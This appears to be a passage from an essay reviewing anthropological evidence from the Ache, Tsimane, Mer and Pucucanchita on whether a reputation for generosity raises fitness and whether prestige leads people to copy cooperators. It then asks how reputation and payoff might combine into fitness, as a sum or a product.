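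This is hard to reconcile with the reputation models, because a score that rose by one point for each gift of meat would treat hunters and collectors alike, but only the hunters seem to benefit. The advantage may not come from reputation. Healthier men could be better hunters and also have more children, and Smith and colleagues could not test this directly. The women they interviewed did not mention turtle hunting among the qualities they wanted in a husband.

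Ability may also affect generosity. *Adaptive personality calibration in a human society* examines how people's embodied capital, such as strength and skill, affects their prosocial traits. If able people have more children and are also more generous because they have more to spare, generosity will correlate with number of children even if nobody rewards it.

### Who gets copied

The second meaning of fitness needs evidence about imitation. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed the leading theory in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). They argued that people learn useful skills by copying those who are good at them, and offer deference, gifts and help to get close to them. Newcomers who cannot judge skill can see who receives this deference and copy that person. Prestige therefore attracts imitators, whose deference gives the prestigious person a further advantage.

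The theory supports the idea that people copy those they admire, but in the theory admiration comes from skill or success, so prestige indicates who is likely to have a high payoff. In the spatial models, however, the admired behaviour may bring a lower payoff.

Prestige could still spread cooperation indirectly. Learners often cannot tell which habits made someone successful, so they may copy generosity along with skill. Among the Ache, 7 of the 10 high producers were generous by Gurven and colleagues' measure, compared with 12 of the 29 low producers. Someone who copied only high producers would usually copy a generous person. But the study did not record whom people copied, and ten high producers are too few to establish the pattern.

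In Pucucanchita, respect and generosity were very strongly correlated (0.93). Part of this may reflect general popularity, since the same people answered both questions in one interview. People with the skill to organise breeding programmes or knowledge of traditional medicines were also among the most respected. The listed sources of prestige for Tsimane men are leadership, oratory, hunting and the skills needed to deal with markets and towns, and do not include generosity.

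Learning from people who provide for others is clearer on Mer, where young men apprentice on turtle hunts under older hunt leaders, who also pay for fuel and equipment. The role they learn includes giving turtles to feasts, although an apprentice may want the skill or the status more than the chance to give.

None of these studies followed people over time to see whether they cooperated more after an admired neighbour did, and the lattice experiments did not test this either. The evidence that cooperation can earn esteem is therefore stronger than the evidence that esteem for cooperators makes others copy them.

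### A sum, a product or neither

Under product fitness, high earners should gain most from a good reputation. But among generous Ache, those who produced a lot did not consistently receive more help than those who produced little, so in that respect the help looks more additive than multiplicative. The help also came when people could not produce food, which is when product fitness would make a good reputation worth least.

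But the bonus also varied. It came from other people, mostly when someone was in need, so it worked more like insurance than a payment in every round.

Neither formula fits people who produced a lot without a reputation for sharing or turtle hunting, because in both, earning more at the same reputation never lowers fitness. Among Ache who shared less, high producers received less help than low producers. On Mer, the best fishermen who did not hunt turtles were on course to have fewer children than non-hunters in general. People may resent those who could give more and don't, but these comparisons involve only three Ache and six Meriam men, so chance could easily explain the differences.

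None of these studies yields a reputation weight, w. Lyle's model of household support has the right form, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 for reputation and 0.27 for herd size, a rough measure of wealth. If support were fitness and herd size were payoff, w would be about 0.64. But support is one of the benefits of reputation, so this number is weak evidence of how reputation and payoff combine in fitness.

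Estimating how payoff and reputation combine into fitness would require data on each person's payoff, cooperation record and later number of children or imitators. Fitness would resemble a sum if a good reputation added the same number of children at every level of wealth, and a product if it added the same percentage.
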